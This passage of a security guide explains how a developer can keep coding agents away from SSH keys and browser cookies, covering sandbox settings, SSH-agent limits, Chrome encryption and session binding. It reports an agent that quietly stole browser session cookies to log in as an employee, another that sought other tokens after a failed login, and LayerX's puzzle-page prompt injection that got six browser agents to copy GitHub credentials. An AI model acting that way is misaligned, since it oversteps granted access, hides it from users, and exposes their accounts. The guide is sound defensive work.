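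If the test shows that the socket is blocked, Dana should normally leave it blocked. On Linux, the only Claude Code setting that lifts the filter is `allowAllUnixSockets`, which opens every socket visible inside the sandbox. One of these may be Docker's, and a command with access to that socket effectively controls the whole computer.

### What each safeguard stops

Dana can also limit how a process that reaches ssh-agent uses the key. OpenBSD's *ssh-add* manual describes the options for time limits, confirmation and destinations.

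| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passphrase on the key file | A thief using a copy of the file | Any use of the key while ssh-agent holds it unlocked |
| Time limit, `ssh-add -t` | New logins through ssh-agent after the key expires | Logins before then, and connections that are already open |
| Confirmation for each use, `ssh-add -c` | Logins that Dana doesn't notice | A login she approves by mistake |
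| Destination limit, `ssh-add -h` | Logins to servers that aren't on the list | Misuse of the servers that are |
| Hardware security key that requires touch | Copying the key, and logging in without a touch | A login that Dana touches the key for by mistake |
| Key in the Mac's Secure Enclave or a PC's TPM, chips that keep keys inside them | Copying the key, even by malware that can read all her files | Silent logins, unless the key also requires a fingerprint or password |
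| Password manager's ssh-agent with approval prompts | Reading the key from `~/.ssh`, and logging in without any approval | Later logins covered by an approval Dana has already given |

The first four can be combined. The time limit and confirmation apply only to the copy of the key in ssh-agent, so they do little unless Dana's key file also has a passphrase. Without one, a program outside the sandbox can read the key from the file and never contact ssh-agent. `ssh-keygen -p -f ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` adds a passphrase to an existing key.

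Dana should also look for `AddKeysToAgent yes` in `~/.ssh/config`. With that line, `ssh` adds the key to `ssh-agent` again the next time it reads the key file, without the limits she set. `AddKeysToAgent confirm 15m` adds it with confirmation and a 15-minute limit. On a Mac that saves the passphrase in the Keychain, `ssh` can reload the key without Dana typing anything.

Showing the confirmation prompt requires a small program, ssh-askpass, which macOS doesn't include. The prompt may also not show Dana which server the login is for. In *SSH agent restriction* (2022), Miller explains that these prompts lacked this information, so an attacker could time a request for when the user was likely to be logging in anyway. Miller thinks hardware keys that must be touched are only a little better against this trick.

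A destination limit works even if Dana notices nothing. If she loads the key with `-h git@github.com`, ssh-agent checks the server's host key in the data it signs and refuses to sign for any other server. `ssh-add` gets GitHub's host key from `known_hosts`, so that file must already contain it when she loads her own key. A key with this limit can't sign git commits, because a commit signature has no destination to check. Anyone who relies on these limits should also have OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026), which fixed a bug that let remote programs use such keys through a forwarded ssh-agent after its owner had locked the agent.

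A new hardware key helps only after Dana removes the old public key from GitHub and the shop's server. Until then, a thief can still use the old private key. In OpenSSH 10.5, `ssh -Z git@github.com` lists the keys `ssh` would try, in order.

Password managers vary in how long an approval lasts. Some settings require approval for every signature, while others keep an approval active for the application or until the vault locks. With those longer approvals, if Dana approves a login from the terminal where the coding agent runs, the agent may be able to log in again without a new approval.

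None of these safeguards reliably distinguishes Dana's own `git push` from one run by a malicious script. *Agent Authenticator* proposes a signing program that would serve only processes it had launched and ask a person to approve high-risk actions, but nobody has built a full version yet.

### Fifteen minutes with a loaded key

Suppose the sandbox lets commands reach the socket. At 10:00, Dana loads her key for 15 minutes with confirmation:

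`ssh-add -c -t 15m ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`

Over the next 15 minutes, the coding agent fetches once and pushes twice. Each command normally opens one SSH connection and needs one signature, so Dana sees three prompts. A few seconds after the second push, a malicious package in the test suite requests a signature, which triggers a fourth prompt that looks like the others.

If each login takes a second, the package could log in 15 × 60 = 900 times in 15 minutes without confirmation, and more often if it ran several logins at once.

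| How Dana loads and uses the key | Prompts she sees | Logins the package could make by 10:15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time limit only | 0 | About 900, to GitHub or the shop's server |
| Time limit and confirmation, and she refuses the fourth prompt | 4 | None |
| Time limit and confirmation, and she approves all four | 4 | One, to GitHub or the shop's server |
| The same, with the key limited to GitHub | Up to 4 | One at most, to GitHub only |

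Cutting the time limit to five minutes would reduce 900 logins to 300, but an attacker needs only one. A login to the shop's server at 10:14 can stay open long after the key expires, and the attacker can use it to add their own key. GitHub doesn't give SSH users a shell, so a login there allows only git operations, such as copying a private repository or overwriting a branch. These can still do serious harm, but the destination limit keeps the attacker off the server and away from the orders database.

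After approving three prompts that looked the same, Dana might well approve the fourth, just as Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts. The prompt is most useful when nobody is using git. If one appears then, Dana should refuse it and run `ssh-add -D`, which removes every key from ssh-agent.

Some developers set `ControlMaster` in their SSH configuration so that several commands share one connection. This reduces the number of prompts, but another process that can reach the shared connection may be able to use it without a prompt.

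### Four working arrangements

In most cases, the coding agent doesn't need Dana's own SSH key.

| Arrangement | Who can push | What an attacker could gain | Where it works with Claude Code's sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana pushes | Only Dana | No credential from the agent | macOS, Linux and WSL2 |
| Git runs outside the sandbox | The agent, after Dana approves | Whatever an approved git command can do with her full access | macOS, Linux and WSL2 |
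| A key limited to one repository | The agent | Access to that repository until Dana removes the key | Linux and WSL2 |
| HTTPS with a narrow token | The agent | Access to the chosen repositories until the token expires | macOS, Linux and WSL2 |

#### Dana pushes

The agent edits the code, and Dana reviews the changes and runs `git push` in an ordinary terminal. This is the best choice for someone who works alongside the agent, because the agent needs no credential and pushing by hand takes a few seconds.

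Git can run scripts called hooks when Dana commits or pushes, and hooks run from her terminal have her full access. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing the hooks in `.git/hooks`, but some projects keep their hooks among other project files, where the agent can edit them. Dana should check those files before she pushes. `git push --no-verify` skips the hook that runs before a push.

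Signed commits fit this arrangement well because a signature means that Dana stands behind the code, so it makes sense for her to add it after the review. If the agent tries to sign and can't, it may skip the signature. In a Cursor bug report, *Agent Sandbox no access to ssh agent* (2025), the sandbox couldn't reach Bitwarden's ssh-agent, and the coding agent had to commit with signing turned off.

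#### Git runs outside the sandbox

Dana can let Claude Code run only git's network commands outside the sandbox, and require her approval each time:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Bash(git fetch *)", "Bash(git push *)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "excludedCommands": ["git fetch *", "git push *"]
  }
}
```

`git pull` is not on the list because it also changes the project's files. The agent can instead fetch outside the sandbox and then merge inside it.

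*1password ssh agent setup*, by janeriklysander, lists `git push` without an asterisk in its example. Under Anthropic's rules, that entry matches only the bare command, so `git push origin main` would stay in the sandbox and fail on a Mac. The example also opens 1Password's socket to every sandboxed command, although a git command running outside the sandbox doesn't need that access.

Claude Code also keeps the whole line in the sandbox if it contains `cd`, uses `git -C` or includes a command that isn't on the list, as in `npm test && git push`. If a push fails for this reason, the agent can run it again separately.

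Dana has to read each command before she approves it, because git running outside the sandbox can connect to any host, and a push to an unfamiliar address could send the shop's code to a stranger. `git push origin main` is easier to judge because `origin` stands for an address stored in `.git/config`, which sandboxed commands can't edit. The warning about hooks applies here too.

#### A key limited to one repository

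GitHub lets Dana attach a public key to a single repository, where it is called a deploy key. The key is read-only unless she allows writing. She can make a new pair named `shop_deploy`, without a passphrase, and add this to `~/.ssh/config`:

```
Host github-shop
    HostName github.com
    User git
    IdentityFile ~/.ssh/shop_deploy
    IdentitiesOnly yes
```

Running `git remote set-url origin github-shop:dana/shop.git` then makes the project use this key. The last line of the configuration keeps `ssh` from trying the other keys in ssh-agent.

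Finally, Dana adds `~/.ssh/config`, `~/.ssh/known_hosts` and `~/.ssh/shop_deploy` to the sandbox's `allowRead` list, and `github.com:22` to `allowedDomains`. The port number allows SSH connections to GitHub without also allowing access to its website. Her personal key stays hidden. A malicious command could still push data to another repository if the attacker supplied a key for it.

The agent's commands can read the deploy key, so malicious code could copy it. The thief would get access to one repository instead of everything Dana can reach, but a deploy key doesn't expire, so she has to remember to remove it. If the key has write access, the thief can also change the repository's workflow files, which tell GitHub what to run automatically, and may be able to use them to get secrets stored on GitHub.

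#### HTTPS with a narrow token

Anthropic recommends git over HTTPS on macOS because it works through the sandbox's proxy. Dana changes the remote with `git remote set-url origin https://github.com/dana/shop.git` and creates a personal access token on GitHub. micahflee's *Sandboxing coding agents* describes a similar setup, in which the agent has no SSH key for logging in and the project is cloned over HTTPS.

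The token should cover only the shop's repository, allow reading and writing its contents, and expire within days or weeks. If Dana doesn't grant the separate workflows permission, GitHub rejects pushes that change workflow files, which makes the token more limited than a deploy key with write access. She shouldn't put the token in the remote URL, because git would save it in `.git/config`, where the agent can read it.

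A credential proxy can keep the real token outside the sandbox, so malicious code inside can't copy it. A network rule can narrow the agent's access further. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* sets up a policy that gives sandboxed Claude Code access to one repository, which should also make it harder to send data to an attacker's repository on GitHub.

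## Why blocking ~/.ssh leaves browser cookies exposed

In 2026, Casa, a Bitcoin security company, described a coding agent that took session cookies from an employee's browser. The employee, who wasn't an engineer, had installed OpenAI's Codex and asked it to export data from an internal web dashboard. The agent had no access to the dashboard and didn't report this. It looked for every browser profile on the computer, opened the cookie databases on disk and extracted session tokens so it could log in as the employee through a headless browser (one that runs without a window).

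The agent opened files that infostealers also open, which set off an alert in the software Casa uses to monitor its computers for malware. According to Casa, the employee soon noticed the problem and stopped the agent before it could send anything sensitive off the machine.

The account is Casa's own, from a post that also promotes the company's security standards. Casa doesn't say whether Codex's sandbox was on, whether the employee had approved any of the commands, or whether the tokens appeared in a command's output. If they did, they would have gone to the model provider before anyone stopped the agent. One incident can't show how often agents do this, but the behaviour resembles that of the Claude Code agent that looked for other access tokens after a failed login.

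If the export had succeeded, the dashboard's records would probably have shown that the employee made it. *Agent Authenticator* lists this misattribution among the common failures in such incidents. It happens because a website can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person whose login it uses.

### Browser profiles are outside the usual deny lists

Blocking reads of `~/.ssh` would not have stopped Casa's agent. Path deny lists usually consist of developer tools' directories, such as `.ssh`, `.aws` and `.kube`. Chrome and Firefox store cookies in their profiles, which are in `~/Library/Application Support` on macOS and `AppData` on Windows.

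Codex's built-in list for Windows leaves browser cookies exposed. In February 2026, OpenAI's code change *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs* excluded ten directories in the user's home folder from what sandboxed commands may read. They include the SSH, cloud and container directories, as well as `.config`, `.npm`, `.pki` and `.terraform.d`, but not `AppData`, where Chrome keeps its profile on Windows. The `.config` entry would cover Chrome's profile on Linux.

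According to its description, the change was made because OpenSSH warns users when other accounts can read a private key. Chrome and Firefox give no such warning to prompt a similar fix for cookies. A later change in OpenAI's *windows-sandbox-rs* also excludes folders that the user's SSH settings refer to, such as a key folder with an unusual name.

### One profile, many accounts

Dana's SSH key gives access to GitHub and the shop's server. Her browser profile probably has sessions for her email, her bank, GitHub, the cloud provider's console and dozens of other sites. Firefox keeps all its stored cookies in one file, `cookies.sqlite`, according to Mozilla.

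Helme (2026) argues in *Device Bound Session Credentials* that a stolen session cookie can be far more powerful than a stolen password, because it gets a thief past even a passkey. Some sites limit the damage by asking for the password or second factor again before a sensitive change. GitHub, for example, does this before it adds a new SSH key, but someone with Dana's cookie could still read her private repositories.

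A read block should cover the whole browser profile, not just the cookie file, because the profile holds other credentials too. Firefox keeps saved passwords in `logins.json` and the material needed to decrypt them in `key4.db`. Unless Dana has set a Primary Password, someone who copies both files can usually recover the passwords. Websites can also keep login tokens in the browser's site storage instead of in cookies.

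### Where each browser keeps its cookies

| Browser and system | Usual location | What protects cookies on disk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome on Windows | `%LOCALAPPDATA%\Google\Chrome\User Data` | Windows data protection and App-Bound Encryption |
| Chrome on macOS | `~/Library/Application Support/Google/Chrome` | Encryption, with the key in the Keychain |
| Chrome on Linux | `~/.config/google-chrome` | Encryption, with the key in the desktop keyring if there is one |
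| Edge on Windows | `%LOCALAPPDATA%\Microsoft\Edge\User Data` | As Chrome on Windows |
| Edge on macOS | `~/Library/Application Support/Microsoft Edge` | As Chrome on macOS |
| Edge on Linux | `~/.config/microsoft-edge` | As Chrome on Linux |
| Firefox on Windows | `%APPDATA%\Mozilla\Firefox\Profiles`; the Microsoft Store version uses a folder under `%LOCALAPPDATA%\Packages` | File permissions only |
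| Firefox on macOS | `~/Library/Application Support/Firefox` | File permissions only |
| Firefox on Linux | `~/.mozilla/firefox` or `~/.config/mozilla/firefox`; snap: `~/snap/firefox`; Flatpak: `~/.var/app/org.mozilla.firefox` | File permissions only |
| Safari on macOS | `~/Library/Containers/com.apple.Safari`, `~/Library/Safari` and `~/Library/Cookies` | macOS privacy controls |

Firefox profiles on Linux can be in either of two default locations because version 147 changed the default for new installations. UbuntuHandbook's *Firefox 147.0 is Out with Custom Shortcuts & XDG Directories Support* (2026) explains that existing profiles stay where they were. Dana should therefore block both locations.

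Settings can also move a profile. To find the one Chrome is using, Dana can open `chrome://version` and look for "Profile Path". Chromium's *User Data Directory* explains that this path leads to one profile and that its parent directory contains them all, so she should block the parent. The document also lists separate directories for Chrome's beta, developer and Canary versions. In Firefox, `about:support` shows the profile's location.

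macOS prevents programs from reading Safari's data unless the user has given them Full Disk Access, a permission in the Privacy & Security settings. For an agent that runs in a terminal, macOS normally checks the terminal's permission. If Dana once gave her terminal Full Disk Access for a backup script, an unsandboxed agent started there can read Safari's files. macOS doesn't normally restrict access to Chrome's or Firefox's profiles this way.

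### What encryption on disk achieves

Chrome encrypts each cookie's value before saving it and keeps the key outside the cookie file. Someone who steals a backup of Dana's profile gets the file but not the key. But Chrome has to get the key every time it starts, usually without asking her for a password, so the operating system must release it to a program running under her account. Whether encryption protects the cookies from other programs on her account then depends on whether the system checks which program is requesting the key.

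On Windows, Chrome originally relied on the Data Protection API (DPAPI), which encrypts data so that only the user's account can decrypt it. Google acknowledged that this protects cookies from other users of the computer but not from malicious programs running as the logged-in user. Most Linux keyrings have the same weakness, because they unlock when the user logs in and then answer requests from other programs in the session. The macOS Keychain is stricter because it checks which program is requesting the key and prompts the user if that program isn't on the key's access list.

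Programs contact the Linux keyring through a Unix socket, so the seccomp filter that stops Claude Code's commands from reaching ssh-agent should also stop them from requesting the key Chrome uses to encrypt cookies.

Codex can run sandboxed commands under a separate Windows account, which helps protect Dana's Chrome cookies. Those commands may be able to read Chrome's cookie file in `AppData`, but DPAPI won't decrypt the cookies for a different user. Firefox's cookies don't have this protection, so the missing `AppData` entry matters more for Firefox. According to OpenAI, the fallback sandbox runs commands under the user's own identity, so Chrome's cookies lose this protection there.

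Some developer tools read browser cookie stores on purpose. *I Audited a Claude Code Plugin That Reads All Your Browser Cookies* describes a testing plugin that can copy the user's real logins into a test browser. The plugin has to decrypt Chrome's cookies but reads Firefox's and Safari's directly. The feature is optional and the cookies stay on the computer, but when the feature is on, the agent controls a browser logged in to the user's accounts.

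### App-Bound Encryption

In July 2024, Google added App-Bound Encryption to Chrome 127 on Windows, to make the system check which program is asking as well as which user. It works like this:

1. Chrome asks a separate Windows service to protect the data. The service runs with system privileges, so an ordinary program under Dana's account can't change it.
2. The service checks which program is asking and includes that program's identity in the encrypted data.
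3. When a program later asks for the data back, the service compares the program's identity with the stored one.
4. If they match, the service decrypts the data. If another program is asking, decryption fails.

Google first applied this protection to cookies and planned to extend it to saved passwords, payment details and other login tokens. Edge has the same protection because it shares Chrome's underlying code.

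Chrome's app-bound encryption stops an agent that simply copies the cookie file and asks Windows to decrypt it. Google intended the protection to make theft harder and easier to notice, and acknowledged that malware could still succeed if it gained system privileges or injected code into Chrome. McCammon and Lambert report in *Stealers evolve to bypass Google Chrome's new app-bound encryption* that several infostealer families have since found ways around it.

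App-Bound Encryption still stops tools that haven't adapted, so Dana should keep Chrome up to date and make sure nobody has turned the protection off. The page `chrome://policy` lists the policies that apply to her browser. If `ApplicationBoundEncryptionEnabled` is set to false, the protection is off. Some companies turn it off so that employees can use the same profile on several computers, which it otherwise prevents. Chrome also records event 257 in the Windows Application log when the check on a program's identity fails, though either theft or a compatibility problem can cause this failure.

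An alert about access to a cookie file also needs investigation. *My Security Sensor Just Flagged My AI Assistant* (2026) describes a developer's test of a rule that flags any non-browser program that opens a browser's cookies. The rule flagged the Claude desktop app, whose built-in browser was using Edge's real profile instead of a separate one. The developer found no sign of theft, but the agent could have acted on any site where the user was logged in. The report covers one Windows machine, and the developer didn't know whether other installations behaved the same way.

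### Device Bound Session Credentials

Encryption protects a cookie only until someone obtains the decrypted value, which works on any computer. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger argue in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that no operating system can reliably prevent cookie theft with software alone, because sophisticated malware can read the files and memory where browsers keep cookies. Google's answer is to make stolen cookies expire quickly and to require a key to renew them. The key stays in the computer's security chip (a TPM on Windows, the Secure Enclave on a Mac).

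Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, describes how a website uses the system, known as DBSC:

1. Dana logs in as usual, and the site's response includes an offer to bind the session to her device.
2. Chrome creates a key pair for this session. The private half can't leave the security chip.
3. Chrome sends the public half to the site, which stores it and issues a short-lived cookie.
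4. When that cookie is about to expire, Chrome asks for a new one. The site can respond with a challenge, which Chrome has to answer using the private key.
5. The site checks the answer against the public key. If it is correct, the site issues a fresh cookie. If not, it can refuse.

This resembles an SSH login, except that Chrome repeats the proof throughout the session. Suppose a site issues cookies that last ten minutes and a thief copies one after four. The copy works on the thief's computer for six more minutes, then expires, and the thief can't renew it. Without DBSC, a stolen cookie might work for weeks.

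#### Where it works

| Browser | Availability |
| --- | --- |
| Chrome on Windows | On by default; Google requires version 146 or later for its own accounts |
| Chrome on macOS | Gradual release from version 147, with some users still excluded |
| Chrome on Linux | Off by default |
| Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi | No release dates announced as of August 2026 |

The last row comes from Clubic's *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session*. Microsoft helped Google design the standard, so Edge may well adopt it.

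On a Mac, a recent version of Chrome doesn't guarantee that device bound sessions will work. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme describes a test in which nothing happened, with no error on either side, because Google had put that copy of Chrome in a comparison group and turned off the part that creates the keys. To check a particular site, Dana can look for device bound sessions in the Application tab of Chrome's developer tools.

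The website also has to support DBSC. Google made it generally available for its own accounts on Windows, including personal ones, in May 2026 (Google, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). Few other sites seem to use it so far. Helme's *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (2026) describes Report URI, a web security service, as one of the first outside Google to offer it to all users. By late September, 67.7% of Report URI's active sessions were bound to a device. Most of its users are developers and security professionals, so a site with a more typical audience might get a different result.

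#### What it leaves exposed

If the browser or the site doesn't support DBSC, the login still works but uses an ordinary cookie. Sessions that were open before Google turned on DBSC stay unbound until the user signs out and back in, according to Google's *Prevent cookie theft with session binding*. Some browser extensions can also prevent binding.

Binding a session to a device key also leaves a gap when someone logs in to one site through an account on another. If Dana uses her Google account to log in to a project tracker, Google may have bound her Google session, but the tracker has its own cookie, which that binding doesn't protect. Ackerman and colleagues are working on a way to tie both sessions to the same device key.

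DBSC also does much less against a program that stays on Dana's computer. The program can use a copied cookie until it expires, then read the next one after Chrome renews it. Casa's agent was running on the employee's machine and needed only one export, so a cookie that lasted a few minutes might have been enough. DBSC mainly protects against a thief using the cookie on another computer. Google says theft of the sessions DBSC covers has fallen significantly, but it hasn't published a figure.

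Companies that use Google Workspace can require a bound session for particular apps. This requirement locks out people on unsupported systems and doesn't apply to mobile apps or programs that use Google's APIs. It also has a grace period after each sign-in.

### Adding browser profiles to the read block

The Claude Code configuration from earlier already hides Dana's browsers from sandboxed commands, because it blocks her whole home directory. The built-in file tools are less restricted, since their rules cover only `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and `.env` files. On a Mac, she can add these entries to `permissions.deny`:

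```json
"Read(~/Library/Application Support/Google/Chrome/**)",
"Read(~/Library/Application Support/Microsoft Edge/**)",
"Read(~/Library/Application Support/Firefox/**)",
"Read(~/Library/Containers/com.apple.Safari/**)",
"Read(~/Library/Safari/**)",
"Read(~/Library/Cookies/**)"
```

On Linux, the equivalent entries are:

```json
"Read(~/.config/google-chrome/**)",
"Read(~/.config/chromium/**)",
"Read(~/.config/microsoft-edge/**)",
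"Read(~/.config/mozilla/**)",
"Read(~/.mozilla/**)",
"Read(~/snap/firefox/**)",
"Read(~/.var/app/org.mozilla.firefox/**)"
```

Someone who denies individual paths instead of hiding the whole home directory can add the same entries, because Claude Code passes them to the sandbox. Blocking all of `~/.config` would be shorter, but it would also block the settings that many command-line tools keep there. For Claude Code in WSL2, the deny rule `Read(//mnt/c/Users/dana/AppData/**)` covers the Windows browsers' cookies.

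The Codex profile from earlier denies access to the whole disk apart from a few paths, so it should block the browser directories too. In a profile that allows wider reading, Dana can block each browser directory with a line such as `"~/Library/Application Support/Google/Chrome" = "deny"`.

These blocks rarely interfere with programming. Automated browser tests normally create a temporary profile, so they don't need Dana's. Other Chromium-based browsers, and desktop apps such as Slack, keep login cookies in separate directories, so they need their own entries. Forgetting one is easy, which is another reason to hide the whole home directory.

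To test the block, Dana can put a text file containing `DECOY` in Chrome's `User Data` directory on Windows, or the equivalent directory on her system, and ask the agent to read it once with a script and once with the file tool. She shouldn't use the real cookie database, because a failed test would send its contents to the model provider.

As with SSH keys, the block doesn't cover hooks or local MCP servers. It also doesn't stop an agent from controlling a browser that is already open and logged in.

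### Prompts to refuse

On a Mac, Chrome's encryption key is in a Keychain item called "Chrome Safe Storage", and Edge's is in "Microsoft Edge Safe Storage". If a prompt requests access to either item for another program, Dana should click Deny. The prompt can also appear for Chrome itself, for example after she reinstalls it, so she should check which program is named in the prompt.

"Always Allow" is the most dangerous answer, because macOS then stops asking about that program. If the program is a general-purpose command-line tool, any script that runs it may be able to get the key. To undo an earlier approval, Dana can open the item in Keychain Access and remove the program from the item's Access Control tab.

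She should also deny her terminal or editor Full Disk Access, or access to other apps' data, unless she knows why they need it. If her terminal already has Full Disk Access, she can turn that access off and restart the terminal.

Windows doesn't normally show a prompt when a program uses DPAPI to decrypt data, so Dana should watch for requests for administrator rights instead. Fixing a failed test rarely requires those rights, and a program that gets them can bypass App-Bound Encryption. On Linux, she should refuse any unexpected request to unlock her keyring while the agent is working.

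### Signing out after a suspected read

Closing the browser or deleting its cookies removes only Dana's copies. To make stolen copies useless, she has to end each session on the website that created it.

How many accounts are exposed depends on what the program read. If it opened Firefox's cookie file, the user should treat every session in it as exposed. If it copied only Chrome's encrypted cookie file, the thief may not be able to use it, but she should still end the sessions for her most important accounts. If it also obtained the decryption key, or if malware may have run, she should assume the thief has everything in the profile, including saved passwords.

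If malware is possible, she should work from a clean device, in the same order as for other stolen credentials. Chrome's settings include a list of sites with stored data, which can remind her of accounts she has forgotten. Menu names change, but these are the usual places to look:

| Account | How to end its sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Google | In the account's security settings, open the list of devices and sign out of each one |
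| Microsoft | Use "Sign out everywhere" in the advanced security options; it can take up to 24 hours |
| GitHub | Open Sessions in the settings and revoke each web session |
| Company login | Ask the administrator to end all sessions, including those in the apps that use the login |
| Other sites | Look for "log out of all devices" in the security settings; if there is no such option, change the password and ask the site's support team to end the sessions |

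Ending Dana's session with the company's central login service may not log her out of the project tracker or dashboard she reached through it, because those sites issued their own cookies.

A user can test whether signing out worked by reloading the page on another device that was logged in to the same account. The site should ask them to log in. If it doesn't, a stolen cookie may still work too.

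Next, she should look for changes that would let the thief back in, such as a new recovery address, an unfamiliar connected app or a rule that forwards her email. She also needs to replace any saved passwords the thief could have decrypted, and delete agent transcripts that contain cookie values. When she logs in again on the repaired computer, sites that support DBSC can bind the new sessions to that computer.

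## Giving an agent a browser without your logged-in accounts

Dana now wants to find out why a button on the shop's checkout page doesn't respond, so the agent needs a browser. If it uses hers, a read block on her browser profile won't protect her accounts, because the agent can use her logins without reading any cookie files.

An agent can control a browser in four main ways:

| Channel | What the agent can do | Who asks Dana for permission | Does Claude Code's shell sandbox apply? |
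| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote debugging | Control pages and read cookies, site storage and open tabs | Chrome, if the agent connects to her running browser | Not to the MCP server that normally makes the connection |
| Browser extension | Read pages, click and type on sites where she is logged in | Chrome at installation, then usually the agent program or the extension for each site | No |
| Desktop control | See approved apps and usually click and type in them | macOS during setup, then the agent program for each app | No |
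| Apple Events, on macOS | Open pages, read tab addresses and sometimes run code in pages | macOS, for each pair of programs | Yes, it blocks them by default |

### Remote debugging

Chrome's remote debugging feature lets another program inspect and control the browser, mostly for development and automated tests. Chrome gives that program decrypted cookies, so encryption on disk doesn't protect them.

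Before version 136, a program running under Dana's account could start Chrome with the `--remote-debugging-port` option and get this access to her normal profile. Attackers used this method more after Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, according to *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025). Chrome now ignores that option and the similar `--remote-debugging-pipe` for the default data directory. They work only when `--user-data-dir` points to a different directory, which has none of Dana's logins. Chrome also uses a different encryption key there, so copying her profile into it shouldn't give an attacker her cookies. The change applies on Windows, macOS and Linux, according to Google's release notes. Chrome for Testing, a separate version for automation, keeps the old behaviour, so Dana shouldn't log in to her real accounts there.

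Google later added a way for agents to connect to a browser that is already running. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) describes the process, which needs Chrome 144 or later:

1. Dana turns on remote debugging at `chrome://inspect/#remote-debugging`. It is off by default.
2. She adds the `--autoConnect` option to the settings of Google's MCP server, now part of Chrome DevTools for agents.
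3. Each time the server requests a debugging session, Chrome asks her to allow it.
4. During the session, Chrome shows a banner saying that automated test software is controlling it.

These steps make a secret connection harder, but the permission isn't limited to one site. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* warns that the agent gets access to all data in the browser profile. If Dana clicks Allow so the agent can inspect the checkout page, the agent can also reach her email.

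Like other local MCP servers, Google's runs outside the shell sandbox. Sandboxed commands normally can't connect to a debugging port on Dana's computer, but on macOS, the `network.allowLocalBinding` setting lets them connect to every local port. Developers often turn it on so that tests can reach a local server. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command could then use a debugger without authentication to act outside the sandbox. Dana should avoid leaving a browser running with an open debugging port, even one with a separate profile.

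### Browser extensions from AI companies

Claude Code can control Chrome, Edge and several related browsers through Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension. Claude opens its own tabs but shares the browser's logins. When it reaches a login page or a CAPTCHA, it stops and asks the user to handle it.

The extension's settings control which sites Claude can use. But in auto mode, the extension skips its own check of a browser action on a site if the reviewing model approves the action. According to Anthropic, the extension still runs its check if Dana's permission rules deny Claude in Chrome access to at least one site. A cloned repository's settings can't turn on the browser connection.

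Claude can also upload files from Dana's computer to web pages through the extension. Her `Read` deny rules apply to these uploads. From version 2.1.293, Claude also refuses to upload files whose names or folders usually indicate credentials, including `.env` and anything under `.ssh`.

OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a similar arrangement. Codex asks before using each new website, and Dana can allow the site for one chat, always allow it or refuse. When she installs the extension, Chrome may ask her to grant it access to data on all websites and to browsing history from all her signed-in devices, so the limit to approved sites comes from Codex, not Chrome. If she turns on "always allow browser content", Codex stops asking about websites but still asks before reading her browsing history.

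Extensions from other developers can add risks. Browser MCP, a popular open-source one, connects an agent to a tab that is already open. Tamasevicius, in *Browser MCP*, found that its local server accepts connections without checking for a token. Another device on the same Wi-Fi network could reach the server, and another program on the same computer could take over the connection and read the data the agent was sending.

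### Desktop control

With desktop control, often called computer use, the agent works from screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. On a Mac, Dana first has to grant the Screen Recording permission, which lets it see the screen, and the Accessibility permission, which lets it click and type. The agent program then asks which apps it may use.

OpenAI's *Computer Use* warns that Codex can act on pages where the user is already signed in, and that websites may treat its clicks as the user's own. The feature can't control terminal apps or Codex itself, or approve macOS security prompts. Codex's shell commands stay in a sandbox, but the sandbox doesn't limit what Codex does in Chrome.

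In Claude Code's command-line version, Claude can look at a browser but can't click or type in it, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. A screenshot of Dana's inbox could still reveal a password-reset code. The limit may not apply in the desktop app, because Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* says Claude can work in a user's browser. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office tasks.

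### Apple Events

Apple Events are messages that one Mac program sends to another to control it. A script can use them to open a page in a browser or list the addresses of open tabs. If Dana has turned on "Allow JavaScript from Apple Events" in Chrome or Safari, the script can also read a page's contents and click its buttons.

macOS asks for permission the first time one program tries to control another. For a command started in a terminal, the permission normally belongs to the terminal. If Dana once let her terminal control Chrome for a script of her own, an unsandboxed agent in that terminal may be able to do the same without a new prompt.

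Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events unless Dana sets `allowAppleEvents` to true. Developers may be tempted to enable this setting when a login page fails to open from a sandboxed command. Anthropic warns that it also lets commands start other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt. A project's own settings can't enable it.

### The LayerX test

In mid-2026, the browser security company LayerX published a test in which it used a web page to get AI browsers to hand over SSH login details from a GitHub repository. It tested five browsers with built-in agents (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and Anthropic's Chrome extension.

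The researchers asked each agent to solve a puzzle on a web page that the researchers controlled. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so the agent learned that normal rules didn't apply. The final step was to open another page and copy some text from it. The browser was already logged in to GitHub, and that page redirected to a repository with a username and password in a plain text file. All six agents copied these credentials to the puzzle page.

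An allowed-site list that excluded GitHub would probably have stopped the redirect. Blocking reads of `~/.ssh` or the browser profile would not have helped, because the agents never opened a local file.

LayerX doesn't report how many times it ran the test or how often it failed, so the result shows the attack was possible but not how likely it was. LayerX also sells software that addresses this kind of risk. The versions it tested may be out of date, since it reported the problem to the six companies between October 2025 and January 2026. It lists OpenAI's Atlas as fixed and says Anthropic's patch failed. Perplexity, which makes Comet, closed the report, and the other three companies didn't respond. OpenAI has since announced plans to retire Atlas, according to 9to5Mac.

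LayerX recommends that agents ask for confirmation before reading anything from a logged-in site. That would help an attentive user, but people approve most prompts, and someone who has told an agent to win a game may approve this one too. If the browser has no GitHub login, the same redirect leads to a login page or public content.

### An unconfirmed report of a shared Edge profile

A separate browser protects Dana only if its data is kept apart from Dana's usual browser. The data apparently wasn't kept apart in the Claude desktop app's browser, according to the developer whose security rule flagged it. *My Security Sensor Just Flagged My AI Assistant* explains that the app used WebView2, a version of Edge's engine that developers can build into their own programs. Programs that use WebView2 normally get a private folder for cookies and other site data. Without that separation, the agent's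 browsing could also leave traces in the user's history.

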